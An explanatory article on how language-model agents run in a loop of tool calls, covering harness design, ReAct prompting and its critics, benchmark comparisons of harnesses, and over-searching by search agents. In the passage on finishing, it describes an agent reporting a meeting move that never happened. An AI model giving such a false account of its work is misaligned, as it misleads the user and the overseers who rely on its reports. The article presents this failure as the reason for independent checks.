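# How language-model agents are prompted to search, ask and act in a loop, and how that loop is automated

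## The basic loop: a model, its tools and the program that repeats the call

A language-model agent is a system in which a program repeatedly calls a language model. On each call, the model's output specifies the next step, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads on the next call. Companies sell such agents as coding assistants, research tools and general-purpose office helpers, which all use much the same loop.

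A language model takes in text and produces text, keeps no memory between calls and stops after one answer, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The model cannot open a calendar, query a search engine or delete a file. It can write a short piece of text in an agreed format that names an operation and its inputs. This structured request is a *tool call*. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own", so ordinary software has to carry out the operation.

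The *harness* is the program around the model that builds its input, runs its tools, enforces limits and repeats the cycle. Older texts call it a "scaffold". Hugging Face still separates the two words, using "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model reads, and "harness" for the code that calls the model and decides when to stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces the name to the straps that tie a draught animal to a cart.

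*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, through a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model's output includes an item that contains an identification code, the name of the tool `shell`, the command `cat README.md` (which prints the file) and the folder to run it in. Codex runs the command and adds a second item with the same code and the contents of the file. This second item is the *observation*, the result of a tool call returned to the model as text or an image. The model receives only a description of the tool and its results, not the program that implements it.

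### The loop as a program

The *context* is everything the model reads at one call: the instructions, the tool descriptions, the request, and all earlier steps and observations. With that term in hand, the *agent loop* fits into eleven lines of pseudocode:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + request
turns = 0
while turns < limit:
    output = model(context)
    context = context + output
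    if output contains no tool call:
        return output
    observation = run(tool call in output)
    context = context + observation
    turns = turns + 1
return "stopped at the limit"
```

Only the fourth line involves the model. The harness handles everything else, including the rule in the sixth line that an output without a tool call counts as the final answer. The limit in the third line is a *bound*, which ends the run whatever the model writes. Without an effective bound, the cycle can go on forever, according to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026). The request in the first line usually comes from a person, but a second program can also supply it.

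Working harnesses mostly add to these lines rather than rearrange them. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop* documents a toolkit that returns the error message as the observation when a tool fails, so the model can try something else on the next call. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness that checks the length of the context in every cycle and, if it passes a set limit, compacts it (replaces it with a shorter version) before calling the model again.

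A usable agent needs very little code. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them for coding agents. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python: a loop, one tool that runs shell commands, a list of messages and two limits. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software problems reported on GitHub, it scores in the same range as systems a thousand times its size. The scores come from different models and dates, so they are weak evidence of which harness is better. The larger systems use their extra code for safety, recovery from errors, cost control and extensions.

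Running even an old model in a loop can greatly improve its results. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University, recalls an early demonstration on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. GPT-3.5 solved 48.1 percent of them in a single pass and up to 95.1 percent in an iterative loop, more than the stronger GPT-4 solved in a single pass. This result fits the account by Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, in which developers worked first on the model's weights, then on the text in its context, and now increasingly on the harness.

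The cycle is older than language models. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, names three forerunners: the sense-plan-act cycle of robotics, the observe-orient-decide-act loop, and the monitor-analyse-plan-execute cycle of self-managing computer systems. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) credits the observe-orient-decide-act loop to the military strategist John Boyd. ReAct, a prompting method that alternates written reasoning with tool calls, introduced a version for language models.

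### Moving a meeting in five turns

Suppose a user types "Move Thursday's design review to a free room" into an office assistant. The harness gives the model four tools: `find_event`, `find_rooms`, `ask_user` and `move_event`. The harness calls the model once per turn, and a run might go as follows.

| Turn | What the context holds | What the model's output contains | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
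| 1 | Instructions, four tool descriptions, the request | `find_event`: design review, Thursday | 14:00 to 15:00, room 2.10, nine people |
| 2 | All of that, plus the first call and the details of the event | `find_rooms`: Thursday, 14:00 to 15:00, at least nine seats | 2.14 (ten seats, no screen) and 5.01 (twelve seats, screen) |
| 3 | All of that, plus the second call and the two free rooms | `ask_user`: does the review need a screen? | Yes, two people are joining by video |
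| 4 | All of that, plus the question and the user's answer | `move_event`: design review to 5.01 | Room changed, notice sent to nine people |
| 5 | All of that, plus the third-floor-free record of the move: the call and its confirmation | No tool call, only a sentence telling the user the new room | None: the loop ends |

The model could not have written the second call at the first turn, because the time and the number of seats came from the calendar. It also had no reason to ask the user a question until the room search showed that the free rooms differed and only the user could choose between them. A plan fixed in advance would have had to guess the time, the number of seats and whether a question was needed.

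The full sequence of outputs, tool calls and observations in one run is its *trajectory*. Liu recommends that harnesses store trajectories so that developers can find faults, auditors can reconstruct what an agent did and, where users consent, laboratories can train models on them. Unlike "trajectory", "turn" has no settled meaning. Bolin uses it for the whole exchange from a user's message to the agent's reply. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which documents a kit for developers building on the company's coding agent, Claude Code, counts turns as the table does.

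Since the model remembers nothing between calls, the harness sends the entire context every time. Let the starting context be *c* tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and let each turn add *k* tokens. Over *n* turns the model then reads

*nc* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in total. With *c* at 2,000 and *k* at 500, five turns come to 15,000 tokens and a hundred turns to about 2.7 million. The second term grows with the square of the number of turns, and Bolin explains how Codex keeps the bill down. Each new context begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the provider can reuse the computation it has already done for that part, and the cost of running the model then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the conversation. The saving matters because agents read far more than they write. Liu cites figures from Manus, a company that runs a general-purpose agent: about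 100 tokens in for every token out, with reused tokens at about a tenth of the normal price.

Reuse does not ease the other limit, the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call. A coding agent may fill the window by making hundreds of tool calls on one request. Compaction frees space by summarizing the conversation, but Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that the summary may omit detailed instructions from early on. If the user in the example had begun a long session by ruling out the fifth floor, a later summary could leave out that rule, and the model would no longer have it.

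*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness by this one job, which is to give the model everything useful for the task, and nothing irrelevant or misleading, at every step. Macedo requires a loop, tools, active management of the context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Read strictly, Macedo's definition excludes mini-SWE-agent, because its message history just grows. But Barbaste and colleagues count it as a harness, and it performs well. Active management of the context therefore looks more like a requirement for long tasks than a defining feature of a harness.

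### Searching, asking, acting and finishing

On each turn, the model can look something up, ask a person a question, change something, or finish. The first three all appear as tool calls in the pseudocode, but they differ in the resources they use and in whether anyone can undo them.

A search usually only reads data. It uses time, money and space in the context, but it changes nothing else, even if it finds nothing useful. Searches are also safe to run in parallel. The kit that Anthropic documents can run several read-only tools at once but runs tools that modify things one after another, to avoid conflicts. A tool's name doesn't always show whether it will change something. The same shell tool can print a file or delete it, so Anthropic's kit treats every shell command as a possible change.

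Asking a question doesn't change the calendar either, but it takes a person's time, and the work waits until they answer. The model can ask in two ways. In Claude Code, it can call a dedicated tool, `AskUserQuestion`, which keeps the loop open and returns the answer as an observation. It can also write the question as its last message, as Bolin notes. The loop then ends, and the user's reply starts a new one. A harness that checks only for a missing tool call can't distinguish such a question from a finished job, which is mainly a problem when nobody is reading.

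Actions differ most in how easily they can be reversed. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. According to Anthropic, these copies cover only files, not actions on databases, deployed software or other remote systems. Moving the meeting is partly reversible, since the user can switch the room back in seconds but cannot unsend the nine notices. Repeating an action by accident can also cause problems. If the connection drops just after `move_event` runs, the harness may have no record of whether the move went through and may try again. Liu therefore wants tools that change shared data to be built so that a repeated call has no further effect.

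Finishing takes almost no work when the model chooses it, and it rules out the other three options. If the model had stopped after the room search and told the user that the review was now in 5.01, the loop would have ended normally with the meeting still in its old room. Macedo gives this failure, in which the agent reports a success that never happened, as the reason a harness needs its own control, which is ordinary code that compares the agent's report with the actual calendar.

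### Workflows and agents

A programmer could automate the same errand without letting the model choose the steps. The code would find the event, list the free rooms with enough seats, take the smallest, move the meeting and send a confirmation. The model would only extract the event's name and the day from the user's sentence. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls this kind of system a *workflow*, because code written in advance determines its path. In an agent, the model directs its own process and use of tools. Programmers still write code for an agent, but according to Liu, that code sets the conditions under which the model may choose steps.

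The workflow would have booked room 2.14, which has no screen, because its author had not thought about screens. It would also have needed one model call instead of the agent's five and followed the same steps every time. Anthropic advises developers to start with the simplest design that works, use workflows for well-defined tasks, and keep agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps.

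The same guide warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. If each step had an independent 99 percent chance of being right and no later step repaired an earlier mistake, a run of 100 steps would finish without error only about 37 percent of the time. Real agents do better when an observation exposes a mistake and the model corrects it, so compounding is worst when the tools return nothing that would reveal the error.

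Fixed sequences have performed well even in programming, where agents are most common. Barbaste and colleagues cite Agentless, a system that always locates the fault, writes a repair and validates it, in that order. It was competitive with agent loops on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of GitHub problems. Liu finds that developers still prefer workflows where regulation, auditing or business rules demand a fixed order of steps. Liu also finds that many production systems combine the two, using a fixed outer sequence in which an agent handles particular stages. For instance, an office could let an agent find the room and settle the question of the screen, and leave the booking to ordinary code.

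## Prompting the model to choose its next step

A language model by itself only continues text, so developers have to get it to choose sensible steps and write them in a form the harness can run. They first did this with special training, then with examples in the prompt, and now mostly with training again.

### Forerunners

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. GPT-3 could not use the browser's commands without further training, so they trained it mostly to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. At each step, the model received a new summary of the question and the current page, then wrote one command, for example to search, follow a link, quote a passage or stop.

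*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system for kitchen robots that used an unmodified language model to rate the robot's skills rather than write commands. For each skill, the program multiplied the probability the model gave to the skill's description as the next step by the estimated chance that the robot could carry it out from where it stood. The robot performed the skill with the highest product, and the cycle repeated until "done" scored highest. The program did not tell the model whether a skill had worked. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added this feedback by writing outcomes and descriptions of the scene back into the prompt. Its model could also ask a person about the scene or the user's preferences.

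In self-ask, another early prompting method, the model splits a hard question into sub-questions and answers them itself. Developers can also connect a search engine to supply the answers, which makes self-ask a form of searching. "Asking" has a different meaning in the agent loop, where the model puts a question to a person, like the one about the screen in the meeting example.

### How ReAct works

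ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, gets the model to choose steps by showing it examples. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, start from a standard description of an agent. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and picks an action *a*ₜ from a set *A* of possible actions, following a policy *π*(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ). The policy gives the probability of each action in view of the context

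*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ).

The right action may follow from the context only after a good deal of reasoning, and a model that must write the action at once has no room for it. Yao and colleagues therefore enlarge the set of actions to

*Â* = *A* ∪ *L*,

where *L* is the space of language, that is, anything the model could write. An action taken from *L* is a *thought*. It changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation. It only lengthens the context, so that *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ), and the model reads its own thought before it chooses again.

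Because *L* is unlimited, learning such a policy from scratch would be hard. Yao and colleagues instead gave PaLM-540B, a large Google model, a few complete trajectories that people had written by hand, and let it continue the pattern on a new problem. They used six examples for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and three for FEVER, where the task is to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it open. The model had three actions:

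- `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name, or suggests five similar names if there is no such page.
- `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the "find" function in a browser.
- `finish[answer]` ends the run with an answer.

Yao and colleagues chose weak search tools, although better ones existed, to force the model to work out in words what to fetch. One of their hand-written examples is a question about the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. A shortened version follows.

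| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the orogeny, then the area its eastern sector reaches, then the elevation of that area | `search[Colorado orogeny]` | An episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
| 2 | Nothing here about the eastern sector, so look for it | `lookup[eastern sector]` | It extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | Find the elevation of the High Plains | `search[High Plains]` | The name refers to one of two regions |
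| 4 | Try the one in the United States | `search[High Plains (United States)]` | The land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| 5 | That range answers the question | `finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]` | None: the run ends |

The first thought is a plan, and the second and fourth deal with results that did not contain what the plan needed. The harness has to find the action in this free text, run it and write the observation underneath. It also has to stop the model after each action, because the model would otherwise continue the pattern and write the observation itself.

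### What the thoughts and searches added

Yao and colleagues created prompts for comparison by deleting parts of the same examples. One version kept only the actions and observations, and another kept only the reasoning, a method known as chain of thought. PaLM is long out of date, so the scores are useful only for comparing the methods.

| Method | HotpotQA, exact matches (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
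|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning alone | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning alone, most common of 21 answers | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions alone | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct first, then most common of 21 answers | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Most common of 21 answers first, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

Adding thoughts to actions raised scores by about two points on each test. Searching did not help on HotpotQA, where ReAct scored lower than reasoning from memory and even lower than a prompt containing only questions and answers. It helped on FEVER, where a true claim and a false one may differ in a single detail. Systems trained specially for these tests did far better than any of the prompts, scoring 67.5 percent on HotpotQA and 89.5 percent on FEVER.

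The best scores came from switching between ReAct and sampled chains of reasoning by a fixed rule. In one version, ReAct goes first. If it has not finished after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER, the program samples 21 separate chains of reasoning and takes their most common answer. The limit loses few correct answers, because fewer than 1 percent of the correct HotpotQA runs needed all seven steps. In the other version, the chains of reasoning go first, and ReAct takes over only if the most common answer appears in fewer than half of them. This rule treats disagreement among the samples as a sign that the model does not know the answer, so it is an early guard against over-searching (searching when no search is needed).

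Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA trajectories by hand, 50 right and 50 wrong from each of ReAct and reasoning alone. They attributed 47 percent of ReAct's failures to faulty reasoning, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23 percent followed searches that returned nothing useful, and most of the rest were correct answers worded differently from the official one. Access to Wikipedia largely prevented invented facts, which caused none of ReAct's failures but 56 percent of those from reasoning alone. However, ReAct's longer, more rigid format introduced new kinds of error.

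The gains were larger on tasks that required acting than on question answering. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, where a task might be to heat an object and put it somewhere. Over 134 games, ReAct succeeded in 57 percent on average across six prompts and in 71 percent with the best one. Prompting with actions alone reached 45 percent with the best prompt. BUTLER, a system trained on 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task, reached 37 percent. On WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products, ReAct bought an item that met every requirement in 40.0 percent of cases, compared with 30.1 percent for actions alone and 59.6 percent for expert human shoppers.

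Yao and colleagues also tested whether the content of the thoughts mattered by restricting them to restating the goal and the current subgoal, in the style of Inner Monologue. The best ALFWorld score fell from 71 to 53 percent. They concluded that the model needed to reason about what to do next and where to find things.

### Did the examples do the work?

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, dispute that conclusion. In the original ALFWorld prompts, both examples show the same type of task as the game, so the model reads two solved heating tasks before it attempts a heating task. Verma and colleagues suspected that the model was mostly copying. They changed the examples but not the games, and ran 134 games with each of two GPT-3.5 models and 60 with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The table gives the percentage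 of games each model completed.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct examples | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved in front of the first action | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| A stock phrase in place of each thought | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
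| One example from another type of task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

The last row is the strongest evidence for their view, since every model's performance collapsed. Part of the collapse may have occurred because the examples also taught the model the game's commands, and an example of putting an object down does not show how to heat one. But missing commands cannot explain a further test, in which GPT-3.5 Instruct read examples of heating tasks, which include picking up and placing an object, and then only had to place one. Its success rate fell from 18 percent to zero.

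Their case against the thoughts themselves is weaker. Three of the four models did better when all the thoughts were moved to the front, but they could still read those thoughts. Replacing the thoughts with a stock phrase made little difference to the GPT-3.5 models and seemed to help GPT-4, but it nearly halved the score of Claude 3 Opus, the best model in the group. With only 60 games, a five-percentage-point gap is three games. The starting scores are also puzzling. GPT-4 completed 23.3 percent of games with the original prompts, while Yao and colleagues had reported 78.4 percent for an older GPT-3 model with their best prompts. Either the newer chat models handled this written format badly or the two set-ups differed in some other way.

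Resemblance between examples and tasks cannot explain all of Yao and colleagues' results, because their prompts without thoughts used the same example tasks and still did worse. The two sets of results are consistent if thoughts helped PaLM once it had closely matching examples, and if much of its success came from the matching. Verma and colleagues tested only ALFWorld, so their findings don't change the results on HotpotQA and FEVER. Still, developers cannot build a general-purpose assistant on a prompt that needs a solved example of every type of task, because users bring tasks that nobody foresaw.

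### Tool calls and trained habits

Developers solved that problem by describing the tools in the prompt and training the model to use tools in general. The description follows a fixed *schema*, which gives each tool's name, what it does, and the name and type of every input. The schema for one tool in the meeting example might contain the following.

```
name: find_rooms
description: Lists free rooms. Changes nothing.
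inputs: date (date), start (time), end (time), min_seats (whole number)
```

The harness no longer has to extract an action from free-form text, and it can reject a call that lacks a date before running it. The same few lines work for every request that involves rooms.

Yao and colleagues found that ReAct was the worst of the four prompting methods they compared on smaller versions of PaLM. Training those models on just 3,000 successful ReAct trajectories made it the best, and the trained model with 62 billion parameters beat every prompting method on the one with 540 billion. Laboratories now do much more of this training. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) describes frontier models that are trained inside a coding-agent loop, with rewards for planning, running and debugging over many turns, and sums up the change as "post-training ate the harness". The paper offers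 this as an explanation of its results but did not test it.

The remaining prompt is closer to a job description than to a set of solved problems. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, present Thea, a robot harness in which a language model chooses among physical skills, as in SayCan, but each skill is offered as a tool. Thea's standing instructions give the agent's role and its rules, such as making one tool call per turn and looking again instead of trusting an old observation. They also include notes on the user's preferences, a description of the robot's body and the definitions of its tools. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured the length of the instructions and tool definitions sent with every model call at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in its open-source rival OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

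Few studies directly compare the old format with the new one. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested four prompting methods on the retail part of τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. The written ReAct format came last for all three models, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. But each combination of method and model covered only 15 tasks, and chance variation between runs was about as large as the differences between methods.

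The thoughts are still used, now as "thinking", the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Whether they help still depends on the set-up. Liu and Han turned thinking off in one Qwen model on 45 hard programming tasks. Its score dropped by 11 points under mini-SWE-agent and rose by two to three points under the other two harnesses. This is weak evidence, since a difference of 11 points is only five tasks.

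Training can also teach a model habits that fail when its tools or harness change. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness with parts that they could switch on and off. In one test they removed the tools for reading, searching and editing files and left only `bash`, a shell that can do all three. The smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, often kept calling the missing tools. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 66 percent of its runs ended after such calls, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. Liu and Han cite a related finding that models trained on trajectories from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. Some of the dependence on familiar examples that Verma and colleagues found in prompts has therefore moved into the training data, where an agent's developer cannot see it.

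### How much the harness still adds

An elaborate harness may add little if the model has already learned in training how to choose its next step. Because the same model in the same harness does not solve the same tasks every time, Liu and Han reran unchanged set-ups and used the variation between runs as a baseline. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In the median comparison, changing the harness altered the result on 13 percent of tasks, the same as rerunning an unchanged harness, while changing the model altered 26 percent. On 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, although one sends about twenty times as much standing text as the other.

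No harness was best across all the models, but some pairings of model and harness stood out. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by eight to nine points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it did not ask the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

Costs varied more than scores. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest but did not solve a detectably larger share of tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the cost gap was under 10 percent. A light harness is not always cheaper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps under mini-SWE-agent and 104 under Claude Code. Because each step sends the whole history again, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite having the shortest instructions.

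Other coding studies had similar results. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found up to 40-fold differences in tokens per solved task, but differences of only zero to eight points in pass rates. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of task explained 32 percent of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7 percent and the harness 0.3 percent. But one model, Inkling, scored six to eight points lower in one harness than in the other two.

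*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites much larger effects from HAL, an agent leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent in SWE-agent, a harness made for programming, and 34 percent in HAL's generalist harness. For o4-mini, the gap was nearly 48 points. A poor fit between harness and test could produce gaps of this size. Liu and Han mention a harness that scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to a benchmark and 73.4 percent with a complete one. The finding that harnesses hardly matter therefore applies to mature, properly connected products on programming tasks.

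It may not carry over to other kinds of work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agree on which models are best, with higher numbers meaning closer agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing, though the second estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.577. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a single benchmark.

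Fan and colleagues found that how much a part of the harness helps depends on the size of the context window and on the model. With a window of 32,000 tokens, managing the context raised success on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 35.7 points, mainly because runs without it overflowed and stopped. At 128,000 tokens the gain was 2.7 points. A tool for keeping a written plan nearly doubled the success rate of Nemotron-3 30B, from 13.6 to 25.2 percent. For the two strongest models, the tool left success almost unchanged but cut costs by about 30 percent, largely by reducing repeated checks after an edit.

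Specialised file tools had a similar but less consistent effect. They raised Nemotron-3 30B's score by 15 points, but the largest model in the family, with 550 billion parameters, scored 3.6 points higher without them, at less than half the cost, because it could combine several operations in one shell command. The effect also depended on the benchmark. With only the shell, Mistral-Medium-3.5 lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified but gained nearly seven on Terminal-Bench, where it already did most of its work through shell commands.

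From their source-code study of eleven harnesses, Barbaste and colleagues hypothesize that success rises with harness complexity and then levels off. Older scores are consistent with this hypothesis. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores of 23.2 to 38.8 percent for GPT-4o, depending on the harness, and 73.2 to 77.6 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, a narrower range even though it mixes two versions of the model. In machine-learning engineering, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* found that search trees, separate planners and teams of workers often made a capable agent worse.

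Simple loops can also do jobs that separate systems used to handle. *Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents JAZ, a small framework in which the model acts by writing code. That code can read the whole history of the run and start further copies of the loop. On tasks that required recalling details from far back in a simulated student's year, JAZ with GPT-5.4 nano succeeded 73 percent of the time. Letta, a system built around long-term memory, succeeded 62 to 67 percent of the time at three to five times the cost. Li, Liu and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and they had to prompt the model with a template for handing on its work when the context filled up.

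An agent can act differently in two harnesses even when its overall scores are similar. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran models both in the harness associated with their own family and in Inspect, a general harness for evaluations. DeepSeek scored 4.4 points higher in its own harness than in Inspect, and GLM scored 6.8 points lower. In one group of cases, GLM failed at nearly the same rate in both harnesses, but in different ways. In its own harness, it acted too early in 66 percent of runs and almost never failed to act. In Inspect, it acted too early in 29 percent and took no action in 37 percent.

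## Searching: when to look something up and when to stop

A model first decides whether it can answer without searching. If it can't, it writes a query, checks whether the results help, and then searches again or answers.

*Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two Qwen3 models that were asked which country the director of the film *The Great Silence* was born in. Qwen3-32B searched for the director, found Sergio Corbucci, searched for his birthplace and answered Italy. Qwen3-1.7B, about a twentieth of the size, wrote that it needed to search but never did. It recalled the wrong director, then switched to Corbucci and guessed that the name was Spanish.

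Their search agent is the agent loop with a single tool and a maximum number of *hops*, or rounds, called *H* here:

```
history = question
repeat up to H times:
    output = model(history)
    if output contains a query:
        history = history + output + search(query)
    else if output contains an answer:
        return answer
    else:
        history = history + output
return a fallback answer
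```

The third branch lets the model use a round only for reasoning. The program checks only the format of the output, so the model must judge whether it has enough information and whether the results helped. It can err by searching unnecessarily or answering too soon.

### Searching too much

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) measured over-searching on 1,188 questions, about half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable ones ask about things nobody knows yet (who won the 2030 World Cup), some rest on a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay), and some leave out a needed detail, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" refers to the country or the American state. The right response to these is to abstain, meaning to give no direct answer and, for instance, point out the problem instead.

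Their measure, tokens per correctness (TPC), divides the cost of all responses by the number of correct ones:

TPC = Σ(*g* + 0.25*x* + 500*s*) / number of correct responses

For each question, *g* is the number of tokens the model writes, *x* the number it reads and *s* the number of searches. A run that writes 300 tokens, reads 4,000 and searches twice has a weighted total of 2,300. If half of such runs are correct, TPC is 4,600. The weights are meant to reflect market prices, but the weight on searches looks too low. At the prices Xie and colleagues quote, $0.60 per million written tokens and $5 per thousand searches, one search costs as much as about 8,300 written tokens, but TPC counts it as only 500.

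The search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini was raised from 0 to 19. Accuracy in this table is the average of the scores on answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Searches allowed | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.40 | 722 |
| 1 | 59.85 | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.85 | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.70 | 6,510 |
| 13 | 60.70 | 8,438 |
| 19 | 60.05 | 9,120 |

On answerable questions, accuracy peaked at around seven searches and then fell slightly. On unanswerable ones, the share of correct abstentions fell from 52.3 to 46.3 percent. The combined score was therefore best at three searches, though it fell by less than one point after that. The rise in token use is much clearer, but its size depends on the set-up. In the main comparison, which allowed ten searches, o4-mini needed only 1,020 tokens per correct response.

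That comparison covered nine models with and without search. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent and lowered correct abstention from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. Much of the drop in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8 to 27.5 percent. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and one of them improved slightly. With search, models abstained least often on questions with missing details, at 22 percent.

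Xie and colleagues suggest that search discourages abstention because documents mostly record what people know rather than what remains unknown. Models abstained on only 16 to 20 percent of unanswerable questions when everything they retrieved seemed to support some answer, but on at least 89 percent when everything pointed to the lack of an answer. Documents pointing to the lack of an answer made up only 13 to 22 percent of the results. Adding more of them to the collection raised abstention by just 3.6 points, perhaps because they ranked too low to reach the models. Telling six models that they could abstain worked better, raising correct abstention by 10 points and cutting the cost per correct response by about a quarter, though accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points.

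Xie and colleagues counted unnecessary searches by taking runs that had ended in a correct answer, stopping them after each search and making the model answer immediately. The models had searched 0.62 times per question on average when 0.36 would have been enough. This is an excess of 70.5 percent, but only about one unnecessary search for every four questions.

Agents search far more on hard research questions. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 such questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People had already marked the documents relevant to each answer, so the team could see when an agent found them. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1 percent of questions correctly with a median of 14 searches. The least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, got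 38.0 percent with 33 searches. Across the six agents, accuracy closely followed the share of relevant documents found and had almost no relation to the amount of text in the context.

Agents mostly found useful documents early or not at all, and in failed runs they kept searching for a long time. Liu, Mao and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 searches would preserve 86 to 92 percent of each agent's accuracy. This is an upper bound because it assumes an agent would give the same answer if stopped early.

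More searching also can't fix every failure. In five of the six agents, 52 to 64 percent of errors came from runs that never found a decisive document. In the remaining failed runs, the agent had retrieved one, so it needed to read or check its results better. Yao and colleagues had seen both kinds of failure in ReAct.

### Why training makes search a habit

Many search agents are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question many times and training makes runs like the higher-reward ones more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct run with six searches gets the same reward as a correct run with none. Because searching often turns a wrong answer into a right one and carries no penalty, the model learns to search every time.

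Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *SAAS* while training a model with such a reward. By training step 50, the model almost never answered without searching. Redundant searches, made after the model already had enough evidence, grew to about half of all searches in that one training run. In three other trained search agents they tested, 19 to 24 percent of searches were redundant.

To reduce unnecessary searches, Tang and colleagues penalized the model by a fixed amount for each search. The model also gave up searches it needed, its accuracy fell below that of the unpenalized model, and training collapsed at around step 250. A fixed penalty also doesn't adjust as the model learns to answer more questions without searching. The share of questions it could answer this way rose from 12.7 percent at step 100 to 24.3 percent at step 300.

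Throughout training, the SAAS method tests what the model knows by having it attempt each question several times with the search tool and several times without it. The results determine the penalty, which is defined in terms of a fixed amount, *α*.

| Result of the attempts | Charge |
|---|---|
| At least two correct answers without search | *α* for every search |
| No correct answer without search, at least one with it | *α* for each search beyond the fewest that any correct run used |
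| Anything else | None |

The penalty for searching applies only to fully correct answers, so the model gains nothing by skipping a search and answering wrongly. The penalty starts only after accuracy has stopped improving, because the model must first learn to search well. Without this delay, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 45.8 to 40.9 percent.

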